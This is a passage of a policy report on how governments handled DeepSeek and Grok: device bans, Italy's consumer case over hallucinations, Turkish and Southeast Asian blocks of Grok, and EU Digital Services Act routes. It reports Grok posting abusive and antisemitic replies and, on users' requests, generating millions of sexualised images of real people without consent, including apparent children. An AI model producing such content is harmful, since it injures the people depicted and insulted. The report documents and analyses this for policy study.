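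These device bans protect the state's own information and do not require DeepSeek to do anything. A new privacy policy or a local representative would not end them, because DeepSeek would still be a Chinese company subject to Chinese national security law. South Korea had both a device ban and a privacy case, and DeepSeek's promises to the privacy regulator concerned only the privacy case.

A government also needs less evidence for a device ban than for a privacy order. PULSE notes that no concrete proof has emerged of DeepSeek sharing data with Chinese intelligence or military services. The lack of proof would seriously weaken a case for keeping the whole public off the service, but it matters less when a government is choosing software for its own staff, who can usually do their work with another chatbot.

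The United States has gone further than banning an app. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a notice that bans DeepSeek from the IT systems of all civilian federal agencies, according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Several federal bodies, including the Navy and the Department of Commerce, had already banned DeepSeek from their devices, as had states such as New York, Tennessee and Virginia. The order behind the notice dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

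Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services that use its models, and they may not buy new ones. The department's main reasons were that sensitive data could reach China and give it "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government agencies, and that the models might contain malware or other security flaws.

The two reasons do not apply equally to every product. If an American contractor runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers, what officials type need not go to China. A ban on that product therefore rests mainly on the fear of hidden flaws in the model. This ban is also the hardest part of the order to carry out, because agencies may not know which models their suppliers use. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls such products a major tracking challenge and notes that the order does not cover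 private computers or personal use.

### Italy's consumer case over false answers

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, which is separate from the Garante, brought the only case about what DeepSeek tells its users. It concerned "hallucinations", answers in which a chatbot presents wrong or invented information as fact.

The AGCM accused DeepSeek of failing to warn people clearly enough about false answers, not of breaking the law by giving them. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, quotes the charge at length. The chat window carried only the words "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek's terms of use said that answers could contain errors, but the terms were also in English and were linked only at the bottom of the homepage.

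The AGCM treated this as a consumer matter even though DeepSeek is free. It argued that choosing one chatbot over its rivals is a commercial decision under Italian law, and that people can't make it properly if they wrongly believe the answers are reliable. It added that the same mistaken belief might lead them to make decisions about their health or money.

DeepSeek replied that no company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were sufficient. But it offered commitments, which the AGCM made binding on 16 December 2025.

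| Commitment | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Permanent warning in Italian | A banner below the box where users type tells them always to check answers, which may be inaccurate. It appears when someone writes in Italian, wherever they are. The sign-up page carries a similar warning. |
| Warnings on sensitive topics | Answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance end with a reminder to check them. |
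| Terms of use in Italian | The site shows them by default to anyone with an Italian internet address. |
| Fewer hallucinations | DeepSeek filters its training data, trains its models to avoid invented answers and gives them access to web searches. |
| Staff training | Workshops teach the relevant teams about Italian consumer law. |

The AGCM thought the warnings and translations were enough to settle the case and welcomed the technical work as an extra. That work goes beyond anything in the privacy cases because it concerns how the model itself behaves. But the text of the commitments, AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), sets no target for the error rate and no test for measuring it, and it lists several of the measures as already done. The AGCM can easily check whether a banner is there, but it would struggle to prove that DeepSeek had not tried hard enough to reduce errors.

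DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 days to report to the AGCM. The commitments have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days, according to AGCM (2025). The AGCM can also reopen the case if DeepSeek gave it incomplete or misleading information.

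The AGCM made similar charges against the French company Mistral and against Scaleup, the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (30 April 2026) reports that all three cases ended with commitments and without a finding of infringement, and that the permanent warnings were in place. Scaleup agreed to explain that Nova AI only passes on other chatbots' answers. The AGCM mentioned a promise to invest in reducing hallucinations only in DeepSeek's case.

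The Mistral case makes it harder to see the AGCM's action against DeepSeek as a response to the company's Chinese origin. The AGCM's complaint applied equally well to Mistral, a French company, whereas the fears behind the device bans did not.

The case also set off a dispute between two Italian regulators. The AGCM asked AGCOM, the communications regulator, for an opinion, and AGCOM answered that it had jurisdiction over the case. AGCOM reasoned that DeepSeek searches the web and combines the results into a single answer, so it works like a search engine and falls under the DSA.

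The AGCM disagreed and tested the chatbot on 10 December 2025. When asked "Hi, how are you?", Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM also noted that DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns that function on, and sometimes not even then. It kept the case and said consumer law would apply even if the DSA also applied.

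### Did DeepSeek ever return to Italy?

DeepSeek answered the Garante within a day and denied that it was in the Italian market. It did not answer the AGCM's first notice, sent in April 2025, so the AGCM published the notice in its bulletin in June. In late August, DeepSeek asked to see the file. The following month its Milan lawyers submitted a plan, and the company attended a hearing. It then improved the plan twice.

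The consumer case was probably much easier to settle than the privacy case. DeepSeek could satisfy the AGCM mostly with banners and translations, and it avoided a finding that it had broken the law. The Garante had already declared DeepSeek's data processing unlawful and objected, among other things, to its storing data in China, which would be far harder to change.

The settlement is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's statement to the Garante in January 2025 that it had not entered Italy. By the end of that year, DeepSeek had agreed to give Italian users their own version of its terms, which the AGCM called the site's first national customisation. To do this, DeepSeek has to recognise Italian internet addresses, and it could presumably use the same method to geoblock Italy, as OpenAI did in 2023.

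The evidence suggests that the service was never formally restored in Italy, though this remains unsettled. No decision lifting the Garante's order seems to have become public. Yet the AGCM described DeepSeek's web chat as accessible from Italy since November 2023, and AGCM officials were using the chatbot more than ten months after the Garante's order. It is unclear whether DeepSeek blocked Italian users at any point in between, or whether the app has returned to Italian app stores.

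The two Italian measures are hard to reconcile. The Garante has ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, while the AGCM has required it to show those same people better warnings for as long as it serves them. The AGCM's decision mentions DeepSeek's withdrawal of its app but not the Garante's order.

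## What happened when Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok?

Turkey, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked all or part of Grok because of what it posted. Italy's consumer authority, by contrast, left DeepSeek running despite objecting to its false answers.

Turkey acted first. In June 2025 Elon Musk promised an upgrade to Grok, complaining of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. In early July, Grok began posting abusive replies on X. News outlets reported antisemitic tropes and praise for Adolf Hitler, and Reuters reported that Grok insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk when asked certain questions in Turkish. Poland's digital minister announced a referral to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about Polish politicians.

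bianet traces the outburst to a temporary change in Grok's content filters, which lifted restrictions on politically sensitive topics. xAI later reversed it. A company can change filters without retraining the model beneath them, so a chatbot's behaviour can change overnight in either direction.

### The Turkish orders

On 9 July Ankara's chief prosecutor announced an investigation, and a criminal judge in the city ordered 50 posts from Grok's X account blocked. The insults the authorities cited are crimes in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. X deleted some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey. A statement from Grok's account, quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, said work was under way to remove inappropriate posts and that xAI had acted against hate speech.

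Some early reports described a nationwide ban on Grok, which never took effect. Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, the minister responsible for telecoms, said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary. Grok still worked in the country when Global Voices published its article. The reports had some basis, because bianet later wrote that the investigation had also led to an order against Grok itself, which nobody carried out. Reuters mentions only the order against particular content. Either way, people in Turkey could still use Grok after losing access to about 50 of its posts.

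The Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that tracks online censorship, disclosed the order against Grok's whole X account in September 2025. The court's name was not public at the time. X had still not carried out the order about a year later, according to an analysis by the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted, reported in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

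The legal basis was Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law. The article lets the authorities block or remove online material to protect national security or public order. In urgent cases the telecoms authority can act first and get a judge's approval afterwards. Press freedom groups complain that judges do not examine these blocks properly.

Contesting a Turkish blocking order can also take much longer than carrying one out. In autumn 2026, the news site T24's website and X account were blocked in Turkey within four hours of a judge's order over alleged "LGBTI+ propaganda". Five days after appealing, T24 had received no answer, according to Bianet's *Erişim engeli dört saatte uygulanıyor, T24’ün itirazı beş gündür bekliyor* (2026).

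Expression Interrupted also found four smaller cases, in which Turkish courts blocked at least 12 of Grok's posts on the same grounds:

- February 2025: four posts about a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without taking the required exam.
- December 2025: three posts about alleged stock-market manipulation involving another deputy minister.
- March 2026: three posts about alleged irregularities in an academic appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University.
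- August 2026: two posts about alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker from a party allied with Erdoğan's.

The tally evidently leaves out the 50 posts of July 2025, so the real total is higher. If the first date is right, Turkey had already issued an order against Grok's output before July, though news outlets widely reported the July order as its first.

X does carry out some Turkish orders against whole accounts. In August 2026 it said it was complying with an order to restrict the campaign account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul, while challenging the order in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu’s campaign account*). It is unclear why X treated Grok's account differently, but the reason may be commercial, since Grok's public replies are one of X's own features.

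### How users got Grok to undress strangers

The Southeast Asian blocks were a response to images made with Grok. In summer 2025, xAI launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). On 29 December, X added a feature that let people alter real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

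Misusing Grok took no skill. A user found a photo of someone on X, mentioned Grok in a post and asked it to remove the person's clothes, put them in a bikini or change their pose. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly without the consent of the person in it, who might be a celebrity or an ordinary user.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Earlier online tools for making fake nudes were not attached to a social network. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

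A post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. Grok writes its own posts, so the admission may not have come from anyone at xAI. An X spokesperson said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, TechSpot reported.

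### What the estimates count

Three groups examined large numbers of Grok's images during the scandal or soon after. The research organisation AI Forensics was first, publishing *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, published separate estimates on 22 January.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
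|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000, made from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

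The Times used two AI models to sort its images, one to find women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. They called the result conservative, and it leaves out pictures that show only men. The Center also used AI to help sort its sample. The Center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Center's wider scope probably explains part of the gap between the two percentages.

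The Center's most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate. Its researchers found 101 such images in a sample of 20,000, about one in 200, and scaled that rate up to the total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which labels the people in these pictures "likely" children. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could shift the estimate further. The figure does not show how many children appeared in the images. It is also not a count of illegal images, because swimwear was enough for an image to qualify.

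AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes children in ordinary pictures and some people who are legally adults, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the lower estimate.

None of these percentages shows how many images depicted a real person who had not agreed to it. The counts were based only on what was visible in each picture, and a bikini picture of an invented woman looks much the same as one made from a stranger's photo. Musk also sued the Center in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times reached a figure in the millions using a different method and far more images, so the evidence for the scale of the problem does not depend on trusting the Center.

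### From warnings to blocks

Malaysia gave the first formal warning. On 3 January its communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X Corp. and xAI demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. X replied on the 7th. The regulator sent a second notice on the 8th and received another reply on the 9th. According to *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026), both replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. User reports can only get a fake nude taken down after Grok has posted it, and the regulator said that relying on them did not address risks that came from the tool's design.

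During this exchange, on 8 January (the 9th in some reports), X introduced its first major limit by restricting image generation through Grok on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could still generate images that undressed a stranger.

On **Saturday 10 January**, Indonesia's communications ministry cut off Grok. An official said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. The minister said the government was temporarily cutting access to the Grok "application", according to the Indonesian text of the statement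 kept by Perpustakaan DPR, the parliament's library.

Malaysia followed with a temporary ban on Sunday 11 January. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) lists Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 among the laws that the images might violate. According to Bernama, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, also cited Malaysia's Online Safety Act and stressed that the restriction covered only Grok, not the rest of X. The regulator said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place, especially for women and children.

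On **Wednesday 14 January**, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then the pressure went well beyond Southeast Asia. California was investigating xAI, and 28 civil society groups had urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to a news agency report carried by LexisNexis. Regulators in the EU and Britain were also asking questions. The new limit therefore cannot be credited to the two blocks alone, and the first limit came before either block.

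The Philippines blocked Grok on Friday 16 January, a day after announcing the block. The communications department (DICT) relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. Officials also accused Grok of violating the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*. X had already offered the department "corrective measures", but the department wanted "concrete, enforceable actions, not just assurances", as quoted in BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026).

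BitPinas gives the clearest description of what any of the three blocks did. When customers of one internet provider, Globe, tried to open grok.com, they got a security warning that pointed to a page named "forbiddenaccess". They could still reach Grok through X, though some X app users also saw connection errors.

The Philippines blocked the part of Grok that xAI had not yet restricted, whether or not officials intended this. The scandal had taken place on X, which had limited Grok's account two days before the block. xAI's own app and website had no such limit, and Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content on them in private.

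### What the company promised and who checked

The three countries restored access in the reverse order of their blocks.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the block | 10 January to 1 February | 11 to 23 January | 16 to 21 January |
| Target | The "Grok application"; at least one user could still open Grok inside X | Grok, but not the rest of X | The standalone website and service |
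| What the company offered | A letter to the minister describing four kinds of measures | Assurances at a meeting | A promise to stop image manipulation |
| What the government said afterwards | It would test the measures and might suspend Grok again | It would keep monitoring and act on violations | It would keep monitoring |

The Philippines reported the broadest promise from Grok's operators. Its cybercrime agency said they had told it the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that would have ended all photo editing on the platform. GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) describes milder commitments, including stricter limits on prompts about real people.

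Philippine officials said they had checked the safeguards, but it is unclear how. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that several agencies carried out a technical assessment before the ban was lifted. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) places the assessment before the ban began. If the second account is right, the assessment examined the original problem rather than the safeguards.

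X's representatives met Malaysia's regulator on 21 January and confirmed that X had introduced the required measures. The regulator lifted its restriction on Grok two days later, after what Wong (2026), in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, calls "initial confirmations". The regulator did not specify the measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). It had also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what these would involve.

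Indonesia kept its block in place the longest and received a letter from X Corp. listing stronger technical protection, restricted access to certain features, revised internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents. RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) reports that Alexander Sabar, a ministry official, called these commitments the basis for evaluation and said the ministry would continuously verify and test them. The commitments are broad enough to cover almost any measure, and the ministry did not publish a maximum error rate for Grok or a list of prompts it had to refuse.

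The timing raises doubts about how much the governments verified. The Times reported on 22 January, the day after the Philippines lifted its block and the day before Malaysia did, that Grok's app and website still allowed sexual content. Even on X, where Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis, it was still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI may have applied stricter settings in Southeast Asia, since Musk said Grok would obey the laws of each country, but none of the three governments seems to have published a test showing that it did.

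They also do not seem to have published any compliance checks since, or to have blocked Grok again by early December 2026. Officials may have tested it privately and found nothing wrong, or they may have stopped looking once press coverage declined, but nobody outside the ministries can tell without published results.

### Were these blocks legitimate?

Turkey blocked Grok to punish insults, whereas Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines used similar measures to protect people from sexual images of themselves.

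The free-expression objection is much stronger in Turkey. Critics quoted by Reuters say the authorities often use the insult law to stifle dissent, while the government says the law protects the dignity of the president's office. That defence is hard to apply to the four smaller cases, which concerned alleged favouritism and fraud. It is also hard to see a claim about a civil service exam as a threat to national security. Chatbots do invent accusations, and an official whom Grok falsely accuses has a real grievance, but blocking a claim does not establish whether it is false.

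The lawyer Faruk Çayır, quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, fears that Turkey will go further and try to stop AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects, which he calls preventive censorship. The orders so far concern only published posts and an account. But the simplest way for a company to avoid repeated orders would be to make its chatbot refuse such questions, and users might never know what information was being withheld.

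Turkey's wider use of blocking makes that fear more credible. İFÖD counted blocking orders against at least 4,947 X accounts between September and November 2026 and named political content as a major factor, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). In October, ARTICLE 19, Human Rights Watch and other groups urged platforms not to take part in this censorship, in a statement published by the Turkey Litigation Support Project, *TÜRKİYE’DE İNTERNET SANSÜRÜNE SON VERİLMELİ, PLATFORMLAR BU SANSÜRE ORTAK OLMAMALI*.

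The courts offer limited protection. Turkey's Constitutional Court found a second violation in a case brought by the news site Diken and Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor, because lower judges had not carried out its first ruling. Bianet's *AYM, erişim engellerine ilişkin ihlal kararı uygulanmayınca ikinci kez ihlal kararı verdi* (2026) reports that the court reminded those judges that their job was to undo the violation, not to question the ruling.

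The Southeast Asian governments had a better case than Turkey. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Banning such pictures takes little from public debate, because people can criticise the government without them. The company could also end the Southeast Asian blocks by fixing a stated problem. Turkey's order against Grok's account had no published condition of that kind.

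Turkey's response was more precise, however. Its July order removed 50 posts and left everything else alone, while the Southeast Asian blocks also stopped people from using the targeted parts of Grok for homework, translation or political questions. The governments answered that the measures were temporary and proportionate, and that X itself stayed open. A list of posts was also no use against a tool that could produce hundreds of thousands of new images a day, which partly explains the difference. Chew Han Ei, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, called the ease of misuse a "design weakness" in an interview with Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*. A design weakness justifies acting against the tool itself, at least briefly.

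Trajano argues that the three governments were enforcing rules on digital safety and rights, not religious morality, and points out that other conservative countries did not block Grok. This fits the Indonesian minister's emphasis on consent, but it fits Malaysia less well. The regulator there also objected to "obscene" and "indecent" images, and a picture can be indecent even if everyone in it consented. Ang notes that both countries have strict rules against online pornography, and that Indonesia has charged OnlyFans creators under its pornography law. Protecting victims and policing decency were both reasons to block Grok in January 2026, but in another case they might call for different responses.

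The Indonesian ministry that acted for victims by blocking Grok has also faced accusations of censorship. The digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi recorded 127 restricted or removed social media posts by 8 November 2026 and attributed 94 of them to the ministry's requests. Of the 127 posts, 32 criticised the president and another 32 criticised the government or its officials, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). The restricted posts included complaints that the president was slow to put out forest fires.

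The ministry replied that it could not confirm which 94 posts the groups meant and offered to compare records. The groups rely on people who choose to report a restriction, so their figures can't show how common such requests are. Berlian (2026) reports in *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam Masyarakat* that the ministry has also defended its rule that platforms must take content down within four hours, insisting that the aim is not to silence the public.

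On 29 September 2026, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the government must send a notice with reasons before it cuts off access to online material, so that those affected can challenge the decision (Wisesa 2026, *MK*). Malaysia had effectively met that standard with Grok, since its regulator wrote to the company twice before acting. The Indonesian ministry said in November that it was preparing a public notice system, but it had not announced a starting date by the middle of that month.

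## What happens when a government reports a chatbot under the Digital Services Act?

Indonesia's communications ministry could block Grok on its own authority, but a government in the EU that objects to a chatbot usually has to persuade someone else to act. Under the DSA, it can send a notice to the company hosting the material or ask the European Commission to investigate. It can also order the host to remove material, but only if another law gives it that power.

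| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | Anyone | The hosting service | Consider the notice and tell the sender what it decided |
| Order (Article 9) | A court or authority that has the power under national or other EU law | That court or authority | Comply as that law requires, and report what it did |
| Referral (Article 65) | Formally, a country's Digital Services Coordinator | The Commission | Nothing, until the Commission acts |

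A Digital Services Coordinator is the national regulator mainly responsible for the DSA, such as Arcom in France or the Federal Network Agency in Germany. The rules in the table come from the Council of the EU's final text of the DSA.

None of these routes has its own list of forbidden content. National law and some EU laws other than the Act determine what is illegal, according to an answer to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy (European Commission (2026)). Holocaust denial on X, for example, counts as illegal content in France because French criminal law forbids it.

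### How a notice can cost a host its protection

Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for what its users store there, as long as it doesn't know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must remove or block the material quickly to stay protected.

A notice can supply that knowledge. Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a colleague on a social network. The colleague can send the network the picture's exact address, explain why it is illegal and confirm that she is complaining in good faith. If the network ignores her, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the picture, and it loses the protection. A court may then hold it liable, but only if a separate law against the picture applies.

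A notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Without that limit, anyone could make an allegation and force a host to choose between deleting lawful material and risking a lawsuit. A public authority's notice has the same legal effect as a private person's. The host must decide on each notice promptly, carefully and objectively.

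Chatbots fit this system awkwardly. A notice can cite the web address of a public reply from Grok or of DeepSeek's page in an app store, but an answer in a private chat usually has no such address. Article 6 also protects hosts only for material that comes from users, and not when those users act under the host's control. Grok's account belongs to the same corporate group as X, so X could struggle to claim protection for Grok's posts even before anyone complains about them.

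### What an order or a referral adds

Article 9, "Orders to act against illegal content", sets minimum standards for orders issued under other laws but does not itself give any authority the power to issue them. The authority must name its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, identify where it is and explain how to challenge the order. The order may cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. For the host, an order differs from a notice in practice because a public body has already judged the content and can be made to defend that judgment in court.

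A referral is a request to investigate a company rather than to remove a particular post. Only the Commission enforces the DSA's strictest duties, which apply to very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 65, a national coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a suspected breach of those duties, or a systemic breach of the DSA that seriously affects users in its country. The Commission can also investigate on its own initiative, so a minister's letter may be enough to prompt it, but neither a letter nor a formal request obliges it to open a case.

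This route is available only if the Commission has designated the service. It designated X in 2023 and ChatGPT, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). For other services, a coordinator must contact its counterpart in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The counterpart has two months to reply.

The DSA allows something close to a block. Once it has exhausted its other powers, a coordinator with authority over the company can ask a court to restrict access for four weeks, and the court can allow extensions. The breach must be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, so insults to politicians would not qualify.

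### Berlin's notices against DeepSeek

Meike Kamp, who heads Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), used Article 16 against DeepSeek in 2025. On 6 May her office called on the company to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it there, or withdraw its app from German app stores, but DeepSeek refused.

On 27 June the Berlin data protection commissioner's office sent notices to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which operate the two app stores (BlnBDI, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The office had coordinated with the authorities of three other German states and informed the Federal Network Agency.

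The office's argument had four steps:

1. The GDPR applies because DeepSeek offers its app to people in Germany, with a German description and a German interface.
2. Personal data may leave the EU only if it remains well protected. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, so Article 46 of the GDPR required DeepSeek to provide other safeguards.
3. DeepSeek did not show that it had them. Kamp pointed out that Chinese authorities have extensive access to companies' data and that users in China lack enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.
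4. The app is therefore "illegal content", and Apple and Google should consider blocking it in Germany.

The last step is unusual because nothing in DeepSeek's app is illegal to read or look at, whereas Holocaust denial is illegal because of its content. But the DSA's definition of illegal content also includes information that breaks the law in relation to an activity, such as providing a service. The theory is therefore arguable, though it stretches a system that people mostly use to report posts and products.

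Authorities usually punish GDPR breaches with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* described a block as a novelty. The Garante's order against DeepSeek did not bind the app stores.

By August 2025 Google had refused to remove the app and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. The authority's annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*, states that Apple eventually refused too.

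The authority then planned to use the stores' internal complaint systems, which Article 20 requires them to provide. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so a company can't leave them entirely to software. If the complaints failed, the authority could go to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21. Such a body normally decides within 90 days, but its decision doesn't bind either side. After that, only a court could force Apple or Google to remove the app.

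The outcome of the complaints does not seem to be public as of early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* still lists the case as under investigation and shows no step after June 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, the notices have changed nothing for DeepSeek's users in Germany.

### Should app stores judge data protection law?

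Theodore Christakis, a critic of the Rome judgment on ChatGPT, thinks Berlin chose the wrong tool. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that such notices press Apple and Google to settle complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country but stay acceptable in another without any binding decision. He would keep the GDPR as the normal route and use an Article 9 order, which a company can appeal, as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no base in the EU.

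The DeepSeek case shows how difficult those disputes can be. Christakis's objection that DeepSeek makes no "transfer" applies only to the data it collects directly from users. Berlin's complaint also concerns DeepSeek passing that data to Chinese companies that process it on its behalf, which may be a transfer even if the original collection is not. To find out, an app store would have to examine the EU's guidelines and DeepSeek's business arrangements.

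This is a good reason to doubt that the notices could work, but it also makes the danger smaller than Christakis suggests. If deciding whether an app is illegal takes a detailed legal examination, the notice does not give the store the knowledge that would end its protection under Article 6. Apple and Google could therefore probably refuse Berlin's request at little legal risk, without having to judge whether the app was illegal.

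The single-market objection is weaker, because an Article 9 order could also apply in only one country. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Italian stores but left it in others. As long as DeepSeek has no EU establishment, national authorities can reach different conclusions about it whichever legal tool they use.

To issue an Article 9 order, Berlin would also need a law that lets it give orders to app stores. The GDPR mainly provides powers over those who process the personal data in question, and Apple and Google do not run DeepSeek's chats. Unless German law provides that power, Christakis's last resort might not be available.

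Berlin defended its notice as a "pragmatic" way to deal with serious breaches. Pulse-Z overstates Berlin's case by claiming that pressing Google and Apple was the only option left once DeepSeek had refused, because Berlin could have issued a formal order against DeepSeek, as Italy did. But the Italian order did not take down DeepSeek's website, so Berlin understandably looked for a company within reach. Christakis accepts that this enforcement gap is real and cites Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has resisted European privacy regulators for years.

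Berlin might have done better by combining the two methods. If it had first issued a formal decision against DeepSeek and that decision had become final, Apple and Google would not have needed to work out the law themselves, and they would have found a notice based on the decision much harder to refuse.

A recent judgment could also make hosts more cautious. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace site, over an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia ruling, the GDPR displaces Europe's rules for online speech* argues that courts are now much more likely to deny hosts their usual protection when someone frames a complaint as a GDPR breach. In that case, however, the woman's personal data was in the advert itself. The data that DeepSeek collects never appears in an app store,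 so a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning well beyond those facts to hold Apple or Google responsible.

In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board told privacy and DSA regulators to consult each other when a case involves both the DSA and the GDPR (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). Berlin had already informed the German coordinator, but that office can't discipline Google for mishandling a notice, so it forwards such cases to Ireland, where Google and several other large platforms have their EU base. It sent 237 complaints there in 2025, up from 83 in 2024, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

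### Poland's letter about Grok

Poland took its complaint about Grok directly to the Commission. In July 2025, after Grok posted vulgar remarks about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians, Digital Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said he would report the chatbot and seek a possible fine against X, according to Polskie Radio.

On 9 July he wrote to Virkkunen, asking the Commission to investigate an alleged breach of the DSA and take "all necessary measures" to prevent further abuses of EU citizens' fundamental rights (Agence Europe, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). The letter also raised systemic risks to those rights (Tar, 2025, *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*).

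That was a sensible way to frame the complaint, because the Commission can examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of letting Grok post in public, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. It does not rule on whether an insult to a Polish politician is lawful.

The letter does not seem to have been a formal request under Article 65, which only a Digital Services Coordinator can send. Poland was still preparing the legislation it needed to enforce the DSA. Polskie Radio reported that the lower house of parliament passed it on 21 November 2025, more than four months after Gawkowski's letter.

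The Commission confirmed on 10 July that it had received the letter and was in touch with X, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). It opened formal proceedings over Grok more than six months later, on 26 January 2026. The next day, Gawkowski said it had opened them at Poland's request, as reported in PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*.

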